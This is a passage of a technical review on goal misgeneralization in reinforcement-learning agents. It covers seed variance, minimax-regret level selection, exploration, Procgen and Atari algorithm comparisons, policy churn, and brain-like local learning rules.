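Competence also varies between seeds. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives results for 20 agents that learned to reach target squares on an eight-by-eight grid, with the same network and update rule. Their success rates in testing ranged from 26% to 67%. Training scores did not predict these rates well. Two agents succeeded in 48% and 49% of their last 100 training episodes, but in 64% and 26% of test episodes, respectively. A comparison of goals has to exclude agents that are no longer competent, and if it excludes more agents from one algorithm than another, those that remain may not be typical.

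The random seed used in pretraining can strongly affect how a language model generalizes after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), models that differed only in their pretraining seed reached similar pretraining scores, but after further training on the same task, their accuracy on unfamiliar examples varied by a factor of 7.2. Only 15 of the 278 pretrained models ended up in the two best groups, and only 2 of those 15 were among the 27 models with the best pretraining scores. Changing the seed of the later training made much less difference, except for models on the border between good and bad.

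Training one pretrained model ten times with each of two algorithms can show how the algorithms differ for that model. The result may not hold for other models, because all 20 runs share one pretraining seed. This problem may be smaller for larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But they measured next-word predictions, and two models that agree on most words can still pursue different goals in rare situations.

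### Choosing the levels by regret

The seed in the yellow-line maze set both the network's starting weights and the levels the agent trained on, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results can't show how much each contributed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the levels deliberately when they compared random levels with high-regret ones in their grid games. In symbols, the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

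$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Their first theorem extends the earlier argument about rare levels by giving the amount of reward that can be lost after training. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the proxy and the rewarded outcome differ in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a fraction $\beta$ of new levels, and that pursuing the proxy can lose more than $C$ in reward in each of those levels. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, then $\Pi_\varepsilon$ contains a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in the new levels and falls short of the best possible reward there by more than $\beta C$.

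A game with two levels shows how this works. In level A the cheese is in the corner, and in level B it is elsewhere. Reaching the cheese earns 1, and B makes up 1% of training. Consider an agent that always succeeds in A and goes to the cheese in B with probability $q$. Its average reward is $0.99 + 0.01q$, so it falls short of the maximum by

$$0.01\,(1-q)$$

If training gets within 0.02 of the maximum, any value of $q$ is possible, including 0. If it gets within 0.005, $q$ must be at least 0.5, so the agent may still ignore the cheese in half of the B levels.

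Now suppose an adversary picks the levels to maximise the agent's regret. The agent's regret is 0 in A and $1-q$ in B, so the adversary always picks B. An agent trained to within 0.02 of the lowest possible regret must have $q \geq 0.98$, however rare B was originally. This objective is called *minimax regret* because the agent minimises the maximum regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem extends the result to any mix of levels: a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward.

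The first theorem shows only that training might reach a misgeneralizing policy. It doesn't give the probability, which depends on the network, the algorithm and the seed. The second theorem assumes that the agent can tell which level it is in, that the adversary has access to levels like B, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

### What happened in the grid games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the agents that missed the cheese after training on random levels were going to the corner rather than getting lost.

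The regret-based methods store 4,096 levels and repeatedly train on those with the highest estimated regret. The simpler method selects only from levels the random generator has produced, while the more advanced one also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, so if the generator always put it there, neither method had a level with the cheese elsewhere to select. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, the more advanced method worked even with such a generator.

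Training longer on random levels helped slightly in the dish game, but it was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. When the cheese was off the dish in 0.1% of levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not achieve what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

As with the colour channels, the input format mattered. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agents the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, to make the dish a more tempting proxy. The extra copies added no information and changed neither the reward nor the algorithm, but agents trained on random levels misgeneralized much less when they received the dish's position only once.

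Some agents trained with the regret-based methods had blind spots, positions in the maze where they failed to collect the cheese even though they succeeded elsewhere. Estimating regret was a bigger problem, especially in the key game, where the exact calculation had to compare 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret can't be computed in complex environments, because that requires already knowing the best policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that the usual estimates still fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They propose a better estimate, but didn't design it to prevent goal misgeneralization.

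Minimax regret also has a weakness that better estimates would not fix. If an agent can't tell which level it is in, some regret may be unavoidable whatever policy it follows. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent's regret is down to this limit in every level, the adversary offers only levels where the agent can't improve. The agent then stops learning in other levels where it could still improve.

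Choosing levels just because the agent earns little reward on them doesn't work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese maze, the agents never became competent. About 80% of the stored levels were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of levels from the usual generator.

### The same levels, different experience

Q-learning and PPO can get different experience from identical levels, even if neither replays surprising experiences more often. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that goes straight to the corner and stays there gets no reward in these levels and learns little about the cheese. An agent that makes more random moves is sometimes rewarded for finding the cheese. The second agent may learn to pursue cheese because it explored more, whichever rule assigned the credit. An experimenter can check for this by counting how often each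 agent reached cheese away from the corner during training. The experimenter can also use separate seeds for the starting weights and the levels, to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

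## Value-based and policy-gradient agents on the same games

Researchers have often trained value-based and policy-gradient agents on the same video games with identical rewards, usually to see which scores higher. Scores are weak evidence of what an agent pursues, but these experiments do show that switching from one named algorithm to another changes much else, including how the agent explores and how consistent its choices are.

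### Scores on Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games and compared PPO with Rainbow on all of them. Both agents used the same type of network and trained for 200 million steps, with three seeds each. PPO scored more consistently, while Rainbow did much better than PPO in several games and poorly in others. Rainbow hardly learned anything with its standard settings and improved only when the researchers ran it on eight parallel workers and averaged their updates.

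The agents trained and played on the full range of levels, so the comparison includes no separate test on new levels. PPO also used a higher discount factor (0.999) than Rainbow (0.99), so a reward 100 steps away keeps 90% of its weight for PPO and 37% for Rainbow.

Kopping (2022) did test on new levels in *Performance Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for the ProGen Benchmark*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. Kopping trained PPO, REINFORCE and two separate implementations of DQN on the same 16 games, again with one network design and three seeds. PPO scored highest in almost every game, although REINFORCE matched it in Plunder.

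The other agents did very badly. Cobbe and colleagues had calculated a "trivial" score for each game by training an agent that couldn't see the screen. On the easy levels, REINFORCE reached or nearly reached this score in only four games during training, and the two DQN versions didn't do much better. Kopping measured generalization by subtracting the score on new levels from the training score. REINFORCE and one of the DQN versions did best by this measure, but that means little because an agent that moves at random would have no gap between the two scores.

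The short training is one likely reason for the low scores. Kopping's agents trained for 3 million steps on the easy levels, where Cobbe and colleagues recommend 25 million. PPO also used settings that its developers had tuned for Procgen, while REINFORCE reused PPO's settings. The two DQN implementations shared their settings, yet in CaveFlyer, Climber and CoinRun one improved during training and the other got worse. If two implementations of the same algorithm can differ this much, one of each is not enough to compare DQN with PPO.

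### Exploration as a rival explanation

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that value-based agents had done worse than policy-gradient agents on new levels in large part because of how the agents explore. DQN usually explores by making a random move some fraction of the time. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this method as still widely used, although it can take exponentially long to cover an environment.

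Their first experiment needs no neural network. An agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 2 points for reaching the top right corner, losing 0.04 for every other step. After training, it has to reach the same corner from the bottom left. One Q-learning agent explored with random moves. Another always picked the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

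where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried move $a$ in square $s$, $t$ is the number of steps so far, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves the agent has rarely tried.

Jiang and colleagues trained each agent 100 times, using the same update for both. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the top left. From the bottom left, the agent that counted its moves reliably found the best route. The agent that explored at random did much worse, even at its best setting, which made 90% of its training moves random.

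Jiang and colleagues also tried two methods that explore crudely but assign credit over a whole run at once: a policy-gradient method and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes each correction back to earlier moves in the run. Both did better than Q-learning with random moves but worse than Q-learning with the counts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these methods can learn about a rarely visited square from a single successful run through it, whereas one-step Q-learning needs several visits to pass the reward back. If they are right, credit assignment over time affects how much an agent learns about places off its usual route. Sarsa(λ) is value-based, so this difference doesn't separate value-based methods from policy-gradient methods.

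This is a difference in knowledge rather than in goals. The Q-learning agents stored a separate estimate for every move in every square, so an agent that fails from the bottom left has not learned what to do there.

### Better exploration in Procgen

For games with images, Jiang and colleagues built a value-based agent called EDE. It extends QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the range of rewards a move might lead to instead of only the average. EDE makes five such predictions for every move and favours moves for which the five differ, since a difference suggests the agent has too little experience with them. This preference affects only which moves the agent tries in training, not the reward.

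On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score across games was almost three times QR-DQN's. The table compares EDE's and PPO's average scores over five seeds in six of the games. The agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The last column gives the trivial score from Cobbe and colleagues.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels | Without seeing the screen |
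|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

EDE's average score on new levels was higher than PPO's in eight of the 16 games and lower in the other eight. So value-based agents had generalized worse partly because of how researchers had made them explore. EDE's settings may have helped it in BigFish, the only game on which Jiang and colleagues tuned them.

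They also tested other explanations. DQN and PPO scored about equally well on average when each trained on a single level, so DQN's trouble begins when it has to learn many levels together. Telling the value-based agent which level it was in didn't help, even in training. Predicting a range of rewards instead of an average did help, but better exploration helped more.

Value-based agents still did much worse than policy-gradient agents in Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the long-range planning these games require. EDE's discount factor of 0.99 may also contribute, since it gives little weight to rewards hundreds of steps away.

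A second benchmark, the survival game Crafter, gave a similar result. Rainbow scored 4.3% and PPO 4.6%, while Rainbow with EDE's exploration scored 11.7%. The main text describes exploration as the only change, but the appendix lists others, including a larger batch size and a different way of sampling past experience. Most of the gain may well come from exploration, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

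How an agent explores might also affect the goal it learns. Jiang and colleagues describe a simplified version of BigFish, as an illustration and not an experiment, in which the agent eats smaller fish and has to avoid bigger ones. In the training level, moving up leads to a small fish and away from a big one. An agent that has only ever moved up has no reason to learn anything about big fish, and in a new level it may swim straight into one. An agent that has bumped into the big fish from several directions is more likely to have learned to avoid it. "Move up" is a proxy, and whether an agent learns it could depend on how it explored, as in the earlier example of an agent that finds misplaced cheese by chance.

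### Why scores do not reveal goals

New CoinRun levels test whether an agent can handle unfamiliar platforms and enemies, but the level generator still puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that pursues the coin and one that just runs right earn the same score.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because different failures can lower the score by the same amount. In Heist, the agent has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem. PPO and EDE both scored above 7 on the training levels, but did worse on new levels than an agent that couldn't see the screen. They may have got stuck against walls where a blind agent would have wandered on. Or they may have been trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, as agents sometimes did in the similar game Keys and Chests.

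Moving the coin would help, but only if the experimenter records more than the score. Suppose two agents each play 100 CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place, with these results:

| | Reached the coin first | Reached the end wall first | Died or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Agent B | 30 | 5 | 65 |

A coin is worth 10 points, so both agents average 3 points per level if neither goes back for a coin it has passed. But agent A is skilled and usually runs past the coin, while agent B is clumsy and usually gets the coin if it survives. In levels where the agent reached either the coin or the end of the level, A got to the coin first 32% of the time and B 86%.

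Even the second comparison could mislead. Agent B may have survived only in levels where the coin was close to the start, and A might have reached the coin just as often in those levels. A fairer comparison would use only levels that both agents can finish, or a version of B trained until it is as competent as A.

### Seven algorithms on Atari

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) compared agents on more than their scores in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They collected agents trained on 55 Atari games by seven algorithms: two policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), three value-based methods (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X), and two evolutionary methods, including evolution strategies. All the networks had the same image-processing layers, but their output layers differed.

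For 13 of the games, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which algorithm's agent had produced a single frame of play. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of an algorithm's frames that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that algorithm. Averaged over the algorithms, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 across the games, where 1 is perfect, so the agents got into different situations.

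That isn't yet evidence of a consistent difference between algorithms. Such and colleagues tested the classifier on a fifth of the frames but don't report holding out whole agents. If frames from the same agent appeared in both the training and the test set, the classifier may have learned features of individual agents, including ones peculiar to their seeds.

In the submarine game Seaquest, A2C, a policy-gradient method, settled on the same poor strategy as both evolutionary methods, while Ape-X reached other parts of the game. Knowing the type of each algorithm would not have helped predict which agents behaved alike.

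The networks also differed internally. In an Ape-X agent that played Seaquest, the researchers found a unit that responded to submarines, but they found no such specialised unit in the evolutionary agents. A unit like this could serve an agent that hunts submarines, avoids them or uses them to find its position, so it doesn't show what the agent's goal is. Each network received the four most recent frames of the game. The networks trained with gradients gave more weight to the current frame than to earlier ones, whereas the evolutionary networks didn't clearly weight any frame more than the others.

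### Two agents that learn from one agent's experience

The problem with all these comparisons is that each agent collects its own experience. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) removed this difference in experience in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

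In the *tandem* experiment, two agents start with the same network design but different random weights. Both use Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating rewards. The active agent plays an Atari game and stores its experience. Both agents then train on the same samples of that experience, in the same order and with the same update rule. The passive agent plays only during evaluation and does not learn from those games.

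The researchers confirmed across 57 Atari games that the passive agent usually did far worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents ranked different moves highest in more than 75% of the situations the active agent encountered.

Missing experience seems to be the main reason. If the active agent nearly always moves left in some situation, its records contain few moves to the right, and the passive agent has little data for estimating their value. If it overestimates that value, it moves right when it plays and reaches situations that the records hardly cover. An active agent that made the same error would try moving right in training, earn less than expected and correct its estimate.

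Further tests support this explanation. When the active agent made more random moves, its records covered more alternatives, and the passive agent did better relative to the active one. When the passive agent trained more often on the same records, it got worse. Training the passive agent on the active agent's estimates of future reward helped only a little.

Another version of the experiment rules out the difference in starting weights as the cause. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it, and stopped the original from learning. The original kept playing, and the copy kept learning from those games. Although the copy started with the same good policy that was playing the games, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest ones. This also happened when the copy used Sarsa's update or learned to predict the total reward that had followed each move, so Q-learning's update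 rule is not the cause.

### What the tandem makes possible

An experimenter can give the passive agent a different algorithm from the active agent's, so that both algorithms learn from identical data. Ostrovski and colleagues tried this once, training a passive QR-DQN agent on a Double DQN agent's experience. The QR-DQN agent did better than a passive Double DQN agent in some games and worse in others.

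This approach has limits for studying goals. PPO doesn't suit the passive position because it is on-policy. A value-based agent can learn from PPO's experience, but it may then play so badly that a probe reveals nothing about its goal. The 75% disagreement was between two agents with the same algorithm, network design and data, so an experimenter who found that much between a Q-learning agent and a PPO agent could wrongly attribute it to the credit rule.

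The third network suggested earlier for CoinRun has the same problem. It would be a passive learner, and it might not finish even an ordinary level.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent did much better when 10 to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and that the gap disappeared at 50%. The gap also closed when the passive agent shared all of the active agent's layers except the last and trained only that one. But each remedy brings back something the experiment was meant to remove. Training on its own data gives the agent different experience from its partner's. With shared layers, it relies on features that the partner's update rule selected, so its own rule has less influence.

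As a compromise, both agents could play and train on one shared pool of experience, half from each. Two value-based agents could then have identical data and still correct their own mistakes. The tandem results don't guarantee that this would work for two different algorithms, and PPO would need a modified update to use its partner's half.

### Preferred moves that keep changing

Value-based agents also change their preferred moves quickly during training, which makes their goals harder to measure. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update to Double DQN on Atari changed the preferred move in about 9% of the situations they sampled. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change it in 10% of situations, and the median answer was 1,000.

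The agent's preferred moves keep changing even after it plays well. In Pong, where the trained agent was arguably perfect, about 5% of them still changed with every update. Training on a fixed set of data didn't reduce this churn much, and neither did replacing the agent's own estimates with the rewards it had actually received. In these tests, only switching from deep learning to a linear method reduced the churn by a large amount.

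Churn also helps the agent explore. In many games, Double DQN learned about as well without random moves, because its preferences changed often enough to give it varied experience. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random moves and also had the agent act on an older copy of its network, which changes only occasionally, performance often collapsed. Giving two agents the same rate of random moves therefore does not make them explore equally. PPO's limit on each update may reduce churn, but the main measurements by Schaul and colleagues covered only two agents, both value-based.

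For a goal probe, the question is whether the agent's destination changes along with its moves. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to reach an object, and each update changes its preferred move in 10% of situations, independently of one another. The chance that the next update changes at least one move on that path is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Most such changes may be harmless. An agent that can reach the cheese by going up and then right, or right and then up, may switch between the two routes without changing its goal. The stable scores in Pong suggest that many changes are like this. But if the agent values the cheese and the corner almost equally, a small change in its estimates could switch which one it goes to, and the result of probing a single saved version would depend partly on luck. Testing several successive versions from the same run would show whether this happens, though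 they would still count as one run.

### Testing saved agents again

Such and colleagues published their trained agents, so some of these questions can be answered without training new ones. The simplest is whether their classifier recognises algorithms or individual agents. The collection has at least three runs per algorithm for each game, so a researcher could train the classifier on two of them and test it on the third. If it still identified the algorithm, the algorithm would have a recognisable effect on behaviour across seeds.

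The collection also allows comparisons between agents of similar skill. For the algorithms that Such and colleagues trained themselves, it includes versions saved at several points in training and a human-level version of each agent that reached that level. Human-level A2C and Ape-X agents would be a much better pair for a goal probe than two final agents with very different scores. DQN and Rainbow are available only in their final versions.

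Such and colleagues couldn't easily change the games, because that would have meant programming in the Atari console's assembly language. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made this easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by introducing HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games that includes simpler versions of the originals. The performance of agents trained with multiple algorithms dropped sharply on the simpler versions, while people's did not. They conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

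This comes closer to a goal probe than the Procgen comparisons do, but a drop in score shows only that something the agent relied on has changed. A true goal probe would have to separate the rewarded object from a likely proxy.

Many saved Atari agents might fail such a test because they lack skill. Cobbe and colleagues trained Procgen agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari agents are trained. The agents seemed to become competent, but almost nothing they had learned carried over to levels in a random order. An Atari agent that has memorised a sequence of moves may likewise fail as soon as anything changes. Comparing the agents that stayed competent could reveal a difference in goals, but only a large and consistent one, because there are only about three runs per algorithm in each game.

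## Brain-like local learning rules against backpropagation

Nearly all the neural-network agents compared so far used backpropagation to determine which connections to change, even when they assigned credit over time in different ways. Instead, neuroscientists often keep the task and the network the same and replace backpropagation with a rule that a brain could plausibly follow. They mostly want to explain how brains learn, but the same comparison could show whether the way credit is assigned to connections affects what an agent pursues.

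### How backpropagation divides an error

Training starts from a *loss* $L$, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Backpropagation works out each connection's effect on the loss with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output. In a network with four layers of neurons, let $x^1$ to $x^4$ be the activity in each layer and $w^1$ the weights (connection strengths) between the first two. Then

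$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w^1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^4}\cdot\frac{\partial x^4}{\partial x^3}\cdot\frac{\partial x^3}{\partial x^2}\cdot\frac{\partial x^2}{\partial w^1}$$

Each factor is the effect of one stage on the next. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The example network has one input neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron, and two output neurons, one for sound and one for smell. All weights start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.2.

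If each neuron simply passes on its weighted input, the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell, while the correct values are 0 and 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound output by 0.2. It also lowers the weight from the input to the hidden neuron by 0.2, because that weight contributed to the error too. The next time the bear sees the river, the hidden neuron's activity is 0.8, and the predictions are

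$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64 \ \text{(sound)}, \qquad 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8 \ \text{(smell)}$$

The bear now expects less salmon, although its earlier expectation was correct. More training would fix this, but the example shows that changing a shared connection to improve one prediction can also alter another.

### Why brains probably can't do this exactly

Backpropagation sends errors back by multiplying them by the weights of the forward connections. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) point out that a brain's feedback pathway would therefore need the values of all the forward weights, and it is unclear how the pathway could get them.

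The brain's many loops add another difficulty, because a neuron's activity now can affect the output much later. Engineers train artificial networks with loops, called *recurrent* networks, by treating each moment as a separate layer and applying backpropagation to the whole stack. This method, *backpropagation through time*, has to store the network's activity at every moment and then work through it in reverse. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules, notes that biological systems do not appear to keep and replay such a record. In much of this literature, "temporal credit assignment" means tracing an error to earlier activity inside the network, not deciding which of an agent's actions earned a reward.

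A plausible learning rule for the brain has to be local, using only information available at the connection it changes. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Generalization Properties of Biologically-Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules*, list this information as the activity of the two neurons the connection joins and chemical signals that reflect rewards and errors. It is an open question whether brains could still come close to backpropagation. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, for example, proposes a circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases for computing and learning.

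### Three-factor rules

The simplest way to learn from reward with local information is a *three-factor rule*:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, M\, e$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in the weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the reward signal, and $e$ is a fading trace of recent joint activity in the two neurons. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* that the trace is needed because electrical pulses in neurons take milliseconds, while actions such as reaching for an object take seconds. The weight changes only if the third factor, $M$, arrives before the trace fades. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* gives a more general form, in which the change can be any function of $M$ and the activity of the two neurons. Many connections typically share the same $M$. Some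 robot controllers, including *SpikeAEC*, use the simple product.

This rule can strengthen a connection that did not contribute to the reward. Suppose a neuron in a maze-running agent responds to corners but has no effect on the agent's movements. If it is active when the agent reaches the cheese, the connections leading into it get stronger. Backpropagation would leave them unchanged, because changing them would not have changed what the agent did. If the neuron later gained some influence over movement, the agent might be more drawn to corners. The choice of rule could affect an agent's goals in this way, but this is a hypothesis, not an experimental result.

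### Feedback alignment and e-prop

*Feedback alignment*, introduced by Lillicrap and colleagues, leaves out the forward weights. It sends errors back through fixed random weights instead. If $W$ is the matrix of forward weights, $B$ the random matrix and $\epsilon$ the error at the output, learning works as long as, on average,

$$\epsilon^{T} W B\, \epsilon > 0$$

The random feedback must point within 90 degrees of the feedback that backpropagation would send. During training, the forward weights adapt to the random ones, so the feedback becomes more useful. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that random feedback works well in shallow networks but gets worse as networks get deeper.

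*E-prop* is designed for recurrent networks. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proved that the exact derivative for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ can be written as

$$\frac{dL}{dW_{ji}} = \sum_t S_j^t\, e_{ji}^t$$

The trace $e_{ji}^t$ depends only on local information. The learning signal $S_j^t$ measures how neuron $j$'s activity at time $t$ affects the loss, including any later effects through other neurons. Those later effects are unknown at time $t$, so e-prop uses only the immediate effect on the output.

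Despite this omission, e-prop can learn a task in which the learning signal arrives late. In one test, a simulated rodent runs down a corridor with visual cues on both sides and then has to turn towards the side that had more of them. Each trial lasts 2,250 milliseconds, and the learning signal is zero until the last 150. E-prop learned the task only somewhat more slowly than backpropagation through time. It could learn the task because some neurons had a firing threshold that changed slowly after they fired, so their traces lasted until the end of the trial.

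When Bellec and colleagues inserted extra layers between the recurrent network and the output, backpropagation through time could still learn the task, but the version of e-prop that copies the output weights for its feedback could not, because the cues now affected the answer only through other neurons.

### Local rules that generalized worse

In *Beyond accuracy*, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks trained with local rules also generalize differently. They compared backpropagation through time with e-prop, a similar rule with random feedback, and a third rule that restores some of the missing influence between neighbouring neurons. They used the same data, loss and network design for each rule. Liu (2024) gives further details in a doctoral thesis, *Deep learning frameworks for modeling how neural circuits learn*.

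| Task | Neurons | What the network had to learn | What changed in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | 128 | Name a handwritten digit after receiving the image one row at a time | New images with random noise |
| Pattern generation | 30 | Produce a fixed wave for 50 steps | Random noise in the input |
| Delayed match to sample | 100 | Report whether two cues, 16 steps apart, were the same | A delay up to twice as long |

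The local rules had a larger gap between training and test performance on all three tasks, and the gap varied more from run to run.

Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Each setting of the network's weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as a landscape in which training moves downhill into a valley. New data shifts the landscape slightly, which raises the loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. They measured the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curved most and found that the local rules settled at more sharply curved points than backpropagation did. Sharper curvature went with a larger gap between performance on the training data and on new data.

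To see why, let $g$ be the exact gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A local rule uses an approximation

$$\hat g = \rho\, g + u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $g$. The number $\rho$ is the share of backpropagation's step that the local rule makes in the useful direction. Liu and colleagues found values between 0.02 and 0.3.

A case with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, so that $\lambda$ is the curvature of the valley. Each update by gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the weight overshoots by more each time and leaves the valley. With the shorter step, each update multiplies $w$ by $1-\rho\eta\lambda$, so the weight can settle in any valley with

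$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\rho\,\eta}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, it can settle in valleys ten times as sharply curved. Liu and colleagues' theorem has a different constant but the same dependence on $\rho$. It covers networks with one output and an error only at the last step.

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because it also lengthens the sideways part $u$. When Liu and colleagues scaled up the three-factor rule to match backpropagation's progress, the numbers in the network soon overflowed. Starting with a high learning rate and gradually lowering it reduced the curvature and the generalization gap, but the gap remained larger than backpropagation's.

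Their most informative test used backpropagation alone. They multiplied its updates by $\rho$, so that it followed the exact gradient but took steps as short as the three-factor rule's. This version settled in regions of the loss landscape with similar curvature to those the three-factor rule found, and it also generalized worse than ordinary backpropagation. So at least part of the difference between the rules seems to come from the size of their steps rather than from which connections they credit. An experiment on goals would need the same control. Otherwise, a Q-learning agent trained with backpropagation and one trained with a local rule might pursue different goals only because one took smaller steps.

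Another limit of the experiment is that the networks were not equally competent, since the three-factor rule reached only about 70% training accuracy on the digits. This doesn't explain the curvature, because the slowed-down backpropagation exceeded 95% and still settled in similarly curved places. Liu and colleagues also describe the relation between curvature and generalization as messy. Finally, the networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, in tasks without a proxy, so we can't infer anything about goals from their mistakes.

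### When activity settles before the weights change

Song and colleagues argue that brains may not approximate backpropagation at all. In what they call *prospective configuration*, the network's activity first moves towards a pattern that would produce the right output, and then the weights change to make that pattern more likely.

They implement this in a *predictive coding network*, where neurons adjust their activity to reduce the mismatch between what each neuron receives and what it does. In the bear example, the input stays at 1, the outputs are held at the correct values of 0 and 1, and the activity $h$ of the hidden neuron is free to change. It settles where the total mismatch

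$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^2$$

is smallest, at $h = 2/3$. With the hidden neuron less active, the network would predict too little salmon, so the rule raises the weight to the smell output while it lowers the other two. If we work through one update with the same learning rate as before, the prediction for sound falls to about 0.85 and the one for smell only to 0.97. For every point by which the sound prediction falls, the smell prediction loses about 0.17 points, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation. Each weight change depends only on the activity of the sending neuron and the mismatch at the receiving one, so the rule is local.

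The two rules predict different learning in an experiment on human movement. Participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. In training, a blue background came with a push in one direction (plus) and a red background with a push in the other (minus). After some trials without a push, the experimenters presented a single test trial, such as a red background with a plus push. They measured how participants moved on a blue background just before and just after the test trial.

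Song and colleagues modelled this with two inputs for the background colours, two hidden neurons for the contexts, and two outputs for the pushes. On a red-plus trial the blue input is silent, so the hidden neuron for the blue context is also silent. Backpropagation changes none of the connections from that neuron, so it predicts no change in how people move on a blue background. Under prospective configuration, the plus push activates the blue-context neuron because the two were paired in training, so that neuron's connections also change.

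People's movements on the blue background changed more after a red-plus trial than after a blue-minus trial. Prospective configuration reproduced this pattern in simulations with 24 artificial participants, the same number as in the original experiment. Backpropagation did not, and larger, fully connected networks gave the same result.

This is only moderate evidence about the brain. Song and colleagues fitted the learning rates and the spread of the starting weights to the human data, and other researchers had already explained the data with models in which people infer the context by Bayesian reasoning. But the simulations show that two rules can produce different associations from the same experience in the same network. An agent could conceivably learn about a proxy this way even when the proxy is absent. If it had always found cheese in the corner and then found some elsewhere, the reward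 might activate its neurons for the corner and change their connections too. It is hard to predict without running the experiment whether this would strengthen or weaken a preference for the corner.

### Local rules that learn from reward

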